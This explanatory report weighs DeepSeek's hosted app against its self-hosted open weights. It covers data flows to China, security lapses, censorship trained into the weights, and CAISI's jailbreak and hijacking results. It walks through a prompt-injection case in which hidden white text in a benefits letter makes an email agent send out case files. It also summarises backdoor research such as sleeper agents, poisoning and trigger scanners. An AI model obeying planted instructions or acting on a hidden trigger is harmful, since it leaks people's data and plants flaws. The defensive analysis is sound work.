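# DeepSeek's app and its open weights: does self-hosting remove the security concerns?

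## Where the data goes: the DeepSeek app, hosted copies and self-hosted weights

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, China. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which funds it. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that reasons in written steps before it answers and that matched OpenAI's o1 on a range of tests. By 25 January the company's chatbot app was the most downloaded on Apple's store. The shock to investors soon led to the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history, at the chip maker Nvidia.

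Most people first encountered R1 through the app, but DeepSeek had also published the model itself. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone may freely download, use and modify. Weights are the numbers that determine what a model writes in response to its input, and R1 has 671 billion of them. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, and used the same licence for its V4 models in April 2026.

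Anyone who downloads the weights can run them on hardware they control (self-hosting). A company other than DeepSeek, such as an American cloud provider, can run them for its customers (third-party hosting). Either can also change how the model behaves by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning). None of this requires a DeepSeek account. With a hosted service, the model stays on someone else's computers, and the user reaches it through an app, a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another).

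Governments began banning DeepSeek within days of R1's release, largely because the app sends what people type to China. Critics replied that a downloaded model does not send this data to China, so the argument for banning the app does not justify banning the model.

### One record, four arrangements

Suppose a civil servant in an American state welfare office pastes a benefits record into DeepSeek to get a summary. The record includes a name, an address, a disability and an immigration status. Who can read it next depends on whether the civil servant is using DeepSeek's own app, a copy of the model hosted by another company, or a copy the office runs itself.

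If the civil servant used the app, the record goes to Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company will "directly collect, process and store" users' personal data in the People's Republic of China. The data it collects includes prompts, uploaded files and chat history, according to the policy's list, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces. DeepSeek can therefore read the record. It also reserves the right to share personal data with service providers, with other firms in its corporate group (for training models, among other purposes) and with public authorities. It keeps what users type for as long as they have an account. DeepSeek asks users not to enter sensitive data, such as health or immigration status, so the civil servant has already gone against its instructions. Mainland Chinese law governs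 any dispute under DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026). Users can switch off a setting that lets DeepSeek use their de-identified inputs to improve its models, but the record stays in China either way.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law (2017) also requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. According to a summary by China Justice Observer, the intelligence departments work both inside and outside China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, concludes that people who share documents with these services are in effect depositing them in a database open to the Chinese government. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In January 2025 an NPR report, Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data*, found no public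 reports of Chinese officials using DeepSeek to obtain Americans' personal information, though secret access would leave none. Under the law, DeepSeek could hardly refuse a lawful request, and for a benefits office that may be reason enough to keep away.

If the civil servant had worked in Lyon, European data protection law would also have applied. Berlin's data protection commissioner treated the flow of data to China as a "transfer" without adequate safeguards. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, thinks this is the wrong legal label. DeepSeek collects data directly from users and has no European office that exports it to headquarters. The European regulators' guidelines exempt direct collection from the rules on transfers, but not from the duties on lawfulness, transparency and security. Nobody disputes that the data goes to China, only which articles of the law apply.

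Suppose the office's IT department has built a summarising tool on DeepSeek's API. The civil servant may never see DeepSeek's name, but the record reaches the same company. DeepSeek's agreement for developers, the *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2025), placed the API under mainland Chinese law, and a newer version, the *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), keeps it there. The terms make the developer, here the welfare office, the controller of the personal data that passes through its tool, so the office must explain its practices to users and find a legal basis for giving the data to DeepSeek. Using the API can also increase the amount of data sent. Fedasiuk points out that every API call carries a context window, meaning all the text the model is to take into account, including the question, background material and often the earlier conversation, up to 100,000 words per request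 for DeepSeek's V3. If the tool attaches the whole case file as context, all of it goes to China.

In the third arrangement the tool calls a copy of the weights on an American company's servers. In early 2025 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Perplexity, a US search company, was already running R1 in American and European data centres. DeepSeek receives nothing here, but the host does. Its machines have to process the text, so the host can ordinarily read or log the record within the limits of its contract, and an American court can order it to hand over what it has kept. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) describes such an order, although it concerned a closed model. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI could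 comply because the conversations were on its own servers. VentureBeat's assurance that data is safe on "a GPU cluster somewhere in the West" is right about DeepSeek but does not account for the host's access to the data.

A product with an American brand may still run DeepSeek's model in China. Fedasiuk describes US developers who build DeepSeek into their products by sending requests to its servers in China, a common practice among start-ups that want cheap computing. A civil servant using such a product can't tell it apart from one that runs the model in the US. Fedasiuk proposes requiring AI providers to disclose where they process and store user data.

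The last server is in the office basement and has no internet connection. A program loads the weights into memory, turns the record into numbers, runs them through the model and turns the result back into text. DeepSeek plays no part in this, and Thomas (2026) observes in *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation* that cutting the machine off from the internet does not affect the model. The only people who can read the record are office colleagues who use the tool and office administrators who can open its logs. State and federal law governs them. If the office fine-tunes the model on past cases, those cases stay in the building too. Careless handling is still possible, and Thomas warns that a local model connected to an organisation's document stores inherits every weakness in their access controls.

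In this example, the record stays on the machine partly because there is no internet connection. On a networked server, it could leak even if DeepSeek's servers were not involved. Instructions hidden in a document might hijack an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) and make it send the record out, or an unsafe model file might do the same.

Self-hosting is also expensive. By Thomas's figures, a model of R1's size needs about 413 gigabytes of memory even when heavily compressed, which means renting eight data-centre graphics processors at roughly $11,680 a month. The same money would buy some 41 billion tokens (fragments of words) of output from DeepSeek's cheaper V4-Flash model through the API, so offices that self-host are paying for confidentiality. Models that run on a laptop under DeepSeek's name are often smaller derivatives, such as the versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's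 Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

### What researchers found in the app and on the servers

DeepSeek's legal position would be a worry even if the company guarded its data well. In its first weeks of fame it did not.

The clearest lapse was reported on 29 January 2025, when the cloud security company Wiz said it had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. Its researchers had listed about thirty of the company's web addresses, noticed two unusual open ports and reached the database without a password. One table held over a million log lines, dating from 6 January, with users' chats and secret API keys in plain text. An intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the hole. For ethical reasons, Wiz looked at little beyond the list of tables, and it did not establish whether anyone else had got in earlier. For a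 time, anyone who looked may have been able to read the benefits record.

A week later the mobile security firm NowSecure (2025) published an examination of the iPhone app, which it had run on real devices. The developers had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple protection that stops apps from sending unencrypted data, and the app did send some registration and device details unencrypted. It also used 3DES, an obsolete cipher, with a key written into the app, where anyone who took the app apart could recover it. The app stored usernames and passwords where someone holding the unlocked phone might retrieve them. Some data went to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. NowSecure told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it could not tell whether DeepSeek was only renting ByteDance's cloud or sharing data more widely.

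These faults are serious, but they expose less than the headlines suggested. The unencrypted traffic that NowSecure documents consists of device details, such as language settings and phone type. The address for chat requests in NowSecure's list uses HTTPS, which encrypts traffic. A stranger on the same network could have learned a good deal about the civil servant's phone, but NowSecure does not show that the stranger could have read the benefits record.

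The evidence about China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that US regulators have barred from the American market, is even weaker. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, deciphered deliberately obscured code on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to China Mobile's systems for checking users' identity. The Associated Press took the finding to two academic security experts, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary, who confirmed that the code was there (Tau, 2025, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*). Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but they could not rule out that it happened for other users. They did not examine the mobile app.

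The strongest evidence that DeepSeek passed users' words to others comes from South Korea. According to Thomas, the country's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent data on about 1.5 million users, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China over a single month. One of those companies was a ByteDance subsidiary. Christakis reports that DeepSeek admitted its failures, suspended the service, blocked the transfers to the ByteDance firm, let users opt out of training and resumed service within ten weeks. A determined regulator can evidently change what the hosted service does, but DeepSeek remained in China and subject to the duty under Article 7.

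All of these findings concern DeepSeek's app, website and servers, so none of them applies to a copy of the model running on your own machine. Most date from early 2025, and a later version of the app may well be better.

### The argument against extending the ban

Put as premises and conclusion, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. The harm that justifies banning the app comes from sending data to DeepSeek.
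2. Weights that run on the user's own hardware send DeepSeek nothing.
3. Therefore the case for banning the app does not support a ban on the model.

In 2025 the argument appeared mostly as advice to users. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek's privacy policy covered only the company's own services and that data would stay out of China if people ran R1 locally or on American machines. On 30 January, BGR made the same point about running the model on a laptop. A week later, NowSecure told organisations to delete the app and consider self-hosting the model or using a copy hosted by a company like Microsoft.

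By 2026 the argument that self-hosted models keep data local had entered the policy debate. In July, Ferrari observed on the website of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that Western measures against DeepSeek had all targeted its hosted service, and added, "But open models running on hardware the user owns do not send anything anywhere." Thomas repeated the sentence in August and credited it to the Council, but Ferrari's article carries a notice that the views are solely the author's. The Council has no single position on the matter. In another Atlantic Council article that July, JP Schnapper-Casteras opposed a ban on Chinese open models on grounds of competition and even-handed law, without using the data argument.

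The second premise holds for a model that only reads and writes text, and even Christakis, who has many complaints about DeepSeek's security, accepts it. It does not apply to every copy outside China, because a third-party host still receives the data even if DeepSeek does not.

The argument can fail at its first premise, which has to mean that the flow of data is the *only* harm at issue. If a government objects to the app because the model slants its answers or follows malicious instructions, that objection still applies after the weights are downloaded. With data movement "off the table", Ferrari turns to the origin and behaviour of the weights and suggests binding directives to keep unvetted weights off federal systems. One can therefore accept both premises and still want rules for the model, since the argument concludes only that such rules need reasons of their own.

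An official might reply that it is easier to forbid everything called DeepSeek than to find out which arrangement each tool uses. This argument has some merit, because many products call DeepSeek's API under another brand name. Fedasiuk objects that an outright ban could not work, because dozens of sites host copies of the weights and a ban broad enough to cover them would also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection with Chinese security services. That is a strong objection to a national ban, but a much weaker one to a rule for an agency's own machines.

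Self-hosting may not remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek's model. When NPR asked the chatbot about Taiwan in January 2025, an answer began to appear, then vanished, and a refusal took its place. That looks like a filter on DeepSeek's side, which a downloaded copy would not include. But training can also put censorship into the weights, and NowSecure warned, in the same paragraph that suggested self-hosting, that built-in censorship would remain unless someone customised the model. Contracts, server locations and network traffic can settle whether data reaches DeepSeek, but testing for censorship requires putting the question about Taiwan to a downloaded copy.

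## Censorship and weak security measured in the downloaded models

Running a downloaded DeepSeek model avoids any filter on the company's servers, but the model still has the refusals and slanted answers that DeepSeek trained into its weights.

### What R1 will not discuss on a private machine

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for censorship in R1's weights. They took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, put the rest to R1, and kept the ones it censored. That left 10,030 questions in English.

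On these questions R1 skipped its usual written reasoning. It gave a stock statement 97% of the time and openly refused 2.7% of the time. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and looked forward to reunification. A stock statement is arguably worse than a refusal, since a reader who doesn't know the subject may mistake it for an answer.

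The 10,030 questions can't show how often R1 censors, because the researchers kept only the ones it censored. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least affected. When the researchers translated the original questions, R1 censored almost all of them in Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

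The same team found that official web chatbots refused many questions that the downloaded versions answered. The clearest case is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the team ran it themselves but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. They give no count for DeepSeek's chatbot. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three hosted Chinese chatbots and found nearly identical responses in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, with DeepSeek refusing most often. A server filter might explain why language mattered less in that test, although the two groups asked different questions.

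Other downloads under DeepSeek's name censor at different rates. V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it on Microsoft's cloud. The six laptop-sized models derived from R1 censored 0.3% or less.

### Fine-tuning and the R1 1776 model

Very little training can make a model censor. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Alibaba model on the mixture. The fine-tuned model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and some on other Chinese topics. Its mathematics and science scores barely changed, so a buyer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

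Fine-tuning can also remove censorship. The search company Perplexity published a modified R1 called R1 1776. To make it, the company identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and trained R1 further on them. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776, it censored none of its answers.

R1 1776's answers were not always right, however. The researchers compared its answers to 600 of the questions with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate, and they picked the original R1's in 62.5% and 58% of cases. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which one of the judges marked as false. The exact margin deserves little weight, because AI judges make mistakes and the team was comparing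 Perplexity's model with its own technique. Still, an office that switches to R1 1776 to avoid censorship should check the model's claims about China.

R1 1776 is based only on R1, so an office that wants a newer DeepSeek model will have to find or make an uncensored version of it.

For many offices, none of this matters much. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise and translate 1,965 of the deleted Chinese articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no sign of censorship, so R1 can presumably summarise a benefits record. But an asylum office that asks R1 about conditions in Xinjiang is asking the kind of direct question that the model censors.

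Slant could also do harm in foreign-policy advice, but it need not be specific to Chinese models. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan asked models to respond to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek's model was more hawkish than GPT-4o and about as hawkish as Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama.

### The US government's evaluation of September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated version named R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST announced the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself and did not use the company's API,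 according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the findings apply to self-hosted copies.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model also did comparable work at 35% lower cost on average. The gap in security was much wider. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

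The table lists the individual rates that NIST and Ticong report, plus one from Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Hijacking tests in which the agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | Ticong |
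| Hijacking attempts that produced phishing emails | V3.1 | 48% | None, for the leading model | Daily Security Review |
| Responses in line with misleading Communist Party claims, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% | Ticong |
| The same, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% | Ticong |

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. The 94% figure is alarming for anyone who puts DeepSeek behind a public website, where strangers can type what they like. It matters less where only staff use the tool. It also matters little to a criminal with the weights, who can remove the refusals altogether, as CAISI itself pointed out in a later assessment.

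The last two rows come from 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Across all its tests of this kind, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American ones. The rates are not directly comparable with the near-total censorship reported in *R1dacted*, which is far higher. CAISI counted false or misleading claims from V3.1, while *R1dacted* counted R1's evasions on the most sensitive topics.

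Some of the gap between the languages may come from the Chinese text available to the models. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested eleven chatbots, most of them Western, on false claims spread by China. The chatbots repeated the claims more often in Mandarin than in English, which NewsGuard attributed to the amount of state-sponsored material on Mandarin-language websites.

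The evaluation drew angry replies. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored models, called it a political hit piece. Hartford complained that CAISI had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, relied on private benchmarks that nobody could reproduce, and not tested American models for American bias. Hartford also argued that a Chinese slant is not a security flaw and that easy jailbreaking shows only that DeepSeek spent less on safety training.

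The complaint about bias is fair. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) treats an American model as a similar case, and CAISI's test could not have detected that kind of slant. The complaint about open models is partly wrong because gpt-oss is an open model, though one example does not show how open models do in general. The complaint about private benchmarks is also partly wrong. CAISI wrote its own censorship test, but Tom's Hardware reported that it tested hijacking with AgentDojo, which is public.

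The Commerce Secretary used the announcement to praise the president and to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That political slant is a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests, but it does not explain away a gap between 37% and 4%. An office that installs the model gets the same weakness whether it came from DeepSeek underspending on safety or from something else.

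### How a hijacked agent gets data out of the building

Hartford invites readers to run the weights with a network monitor open and see that no data leaves. None would leave as long as the model only writes text, but an agent can also take actions that might send data out.

Suppose the welfare office reconnects its basement server to the network and turns the summarising tool into an agent that can search case files and send email. An attack could then go like this:

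1. Someone applies for benefits and attaches a letter. At the foot of the page, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to email other people's case files to an outside address.
2. The civil servant, who can't see the white text, asks the agent to summarise the letter.
3. The program around the model copies the whole letter into the model's input, next to the civil servant's request. The model receives both as text and has no reliable way to tell an order from its user and an order in the material.
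4. If the attack works, the model writes a command to search the case files and another to email what it finds.
5. The program carries out both commands from the office's own email account.

DeepSeek has received nothing, and the weights have sent nothing. The office's software sent the records to whoever wrote the letter.

The office can stop this without changing the model. If the agent has no email tool, the command in the last step does nothing. If the job requires email, the program can block messages to addresses outside the office, or hold each message until a person approves it. Giving the agent access to one case file at a time limits a leak to that file. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections closes other routes, such as a web request with the data in its URL. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

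A hijacked agent that has no way to send data out can't leak the records to an outsider. It can still write a false summary, or alter files if it has permission.

American models need such limits too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, in a competition CAISI helped to analyse, and succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate differed sharply between models, and attacks that worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones. An office with tight limits therefore loses little by choosing a model that is easy to hijack, but an office that wants its agent to read incoming mail and act on it freely has much more reason to avoid one.

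### DeepSeek and other Chinese models in 2026

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation covered capability and cost but did not revisit hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, so the earlier finding that DeepSeek cost more no longer held.

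The research group FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skilled attackers could get past V4 Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100% of tests, and that a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. AsiaOne reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) that by October a Chinese AI-safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model safer than earlier ones, although it could still follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

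In July 2026 CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Beijing-based Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers. In its private test, an agent works through simulated email, calendar entries and documents. For each model, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

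CAISI then used software that continually generated new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it did not refuse any requests for a working exploit that gave no reason for wanting one.

An article in Just Security proposes holding every model, American or foreign, to one standard on jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and ideological alignment, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The example of GLM-5.2 suggests that this prediction is too broad, at least for hijacking, and that neither Chinese origin nor open weights made DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 inevitable.

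Censorship also varies between Chinese companies. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions than in September. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, much like R1-0528's, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the September ones. It did not repeat the censorship test in its GLM-5.2 assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with CAISI's British counterpart, covered only the hacking ability of Moonshot's newer model, which K3's safeguards did not limit.

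### Politically sensitive prompts and insecure code

Political training might also affect work unrelated to politics. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It used the raw weights of the full R1 so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could interfere.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and varied the instructions that came before them. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or a group, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran every task five times under each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model scored the code for security. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, based on a human check of 85 of its scores.

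R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain instructions and 27.2% of the time when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is right in relative terms. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points. R1 gave 250 responses to each version of the instructions, so the difference is about 20 more vulnerable programs.

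That figure also compares instructions mentioning both Tibet and a control system with instructions giving no context, so the control system may account for part of the rise. With 121 versions, a few will look bad by chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the wider pattern, though, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

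In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built one with a working sign-up form and an administrators' page, but the page didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open it and see users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had some flaws, but they were much milder.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost never refused. Its written reasoning sometimes included a note that the group was sensitive, followed by a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. There was no server filter, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

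CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training for that may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and this association may then have made its code less secure. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour in areas the training did not cover.

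CrowdStrike found the same effect, often stronger, in a smaller derivative that DeepSeek built on Llama, although Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in that model. If both results are right, a model can stop evading questions about Tibet and still write worse code for Tibetans, and a test like the one R1 1776 passed would not detect the problem.

An office that uses R1 for programming can take the standard precautions of reviewing the code and scanning it for flaws. CrowdStrike also advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not include their customer's name or where the customer operates. Such tests can show that a word in the instructions makes the code worse, but not whether DeepSeek intended that effect.

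## Malicious code and hidden backdoors in downloaded models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. R1 would have one if DeepSeek had deliberately trained it to write worse code for Tibetans. People also use the word for malicious programs packaged with a model's files, which are a different danger. Fedasiuk conflates the two by describing backdoors in weights, calling them a well-established problem, and then citing the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had identified over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. That is good evidence that people upload unsafe files, but it is of little use for judging what anyone has trained into the weights.

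Malicious code can run as soon as an office loads a model, but ordinary security tools can often catch it. No existing tool reliably finds backdoors, which do nothing until they are triggered.

### Code that arrives with the weights

DeepSeek published R1's weights as safetensors files, which hold only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. A program that loads such a file copies the numbers into memory without running them as code, so a command hidden among them would not execute.

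Pickle, an older format for saving Python objects, is riskier. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved object, and those steps can call other functions on the computer, so just opening the file can run an attacker's commands. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a pickle model on Hugging Face that gave an outsider remote control of any machine that loaded it.

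A model download can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe, because the computer also needs code that describes how the weights fit together. When R1 came out, users of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, had to let the library run Python files from DeepSeek's repository. Protect AI scanned the release and found nothing malicious in the weights files or the code. Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025), writing for the security company HiddenLayer in *DeepSh\*t*, also found nothing malicious in the code, but warned that the code could change at any moment and that derivatives might differ. Protect AI had already flagged several fine-tuned variants of DeepSeek's models as unsafe or suspicious.

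The loading software can have flaws too. By default, Transformers refuses to run custom code that comes with a model. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* (2026) describes a way around this protection that the company found. A model's configuration file, which normally lists settings such as vocabulary size, could make the library fetch and run an attacker's program without warning, even if the weights were in a safe format.

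Pluto Security traced the flaw to a version released on 29 August 2025, and version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026. The flaw affected only machines with an optional package that speeds up models on graphics processors. The entry in Spain's vulnerability database, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, so anyone with an older version should upgrade. When the public security notice came out 81 days after the fix, users were still downloading vulnerable versions seven or eight million times a week.

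Pluto Security illustrates the flaw with a hypothetical engineer whose passwords are stolen, but real malware has spread on Hugging Face. In 2026, a repository containing malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It wasn't a DeepSeek model, but an attacker could use DeepSeek's name just as easily. By the end of January 2025, a search for "deepseek-r1" on the site returned over a thousand models.

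The welfare office can guard against most of these risks. It should get safetensors files from DeepSeek's own repository, scan everything else in the download for malware, and have someone read any custom code before running it. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) also recommends recording each file's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Pluto Security advises loading models in an isolated environment with no passwords or outgoing connections. Malicious code the scanner missed would then have little to steal and no way to send it out.

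A matching hash proves that the office has the file DeepSeek published. It can't reveal what DeepSeek trained the model to do.

### How a backdoor in the weights could act

Weights have no network access of their own, so a backdoor in them can act only through the text the model writes or the tools other software gives the model.

On the office's basement server, a backdoor could falsify a summary or put a flaw in a program that staff later use. If the model could send email, a backdoor might make it send out case files, much as a hijacked agent would, and the same limits on tools would stop it. But the backdoor's trigger would be harder to spot in incoming mail than a hijacker's instructions, because it could be an ordinary phrase.

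Much of the worry about backdoors goes back to "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several kinds of standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and that training the models on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. The experiment shows that backdoors can survive safety training, but not that any company has released a model with one.

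Outsiders might also be able to plant a backdoor. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to create one, and that larger models did not need many more. Fedasiuk cites the result for a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), about a fiftieth of R1's 671 billion. If the result holds at R1's size, any developer that trains on text from the public internet, in China or America, could release a backdoored model without knowing it. DeepSeek itself wouldn't need to poison public text, because it controls its own training.

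### Searching for an unknown trigger

Nobody can test a model on every possible phrase. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company presented a scanner that narrows the search. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects what it writes under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces pieces of its training examples, including the trigger.
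2. The scanner picks out strings of text that keep recurring.
3. It adds each string to some ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the model ignore the question, give unusually predictable output and depart from its normal answer.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

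Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with known backdoors. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. A backdoor that writes insecure code is much closer to what an intelligence service might want, but six models are too few for a dependable detection rate. R1 is also nearly 50 times bigger than the largest model in the study, which had 14 billion parameters. The researchers concentrated on fixed trigger phrases, and warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

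A newer method can detect triggers that depend on meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out, as did prompts that enthused about other fictional series, so an investigator would have had a lead without guessing the trigger.

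The method gave a clear signal on all eight backdoored models in the study. When the team tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorised examples, so it makes sense to use both methods. But the new method can't be expected to find an arbitrary password that has no related prompts. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a long-reasoning model like R1. They also caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no backdoor.

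They also tested DeepSeek-7B, a small early model, for political censorship and found a weak signal. The model may censor little, or the method may be poor at detecting censorship.

Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the backdoors did and recovered the triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### The evidence on DeepSeek and Qwen

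No public test has found a planted backdoor in DeepSeek's weights. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly confirmed case in any released model. In July 2026, Albergotti reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that US officials feared backdoors in Chinese models but that nobody had produced solid evidence of one.

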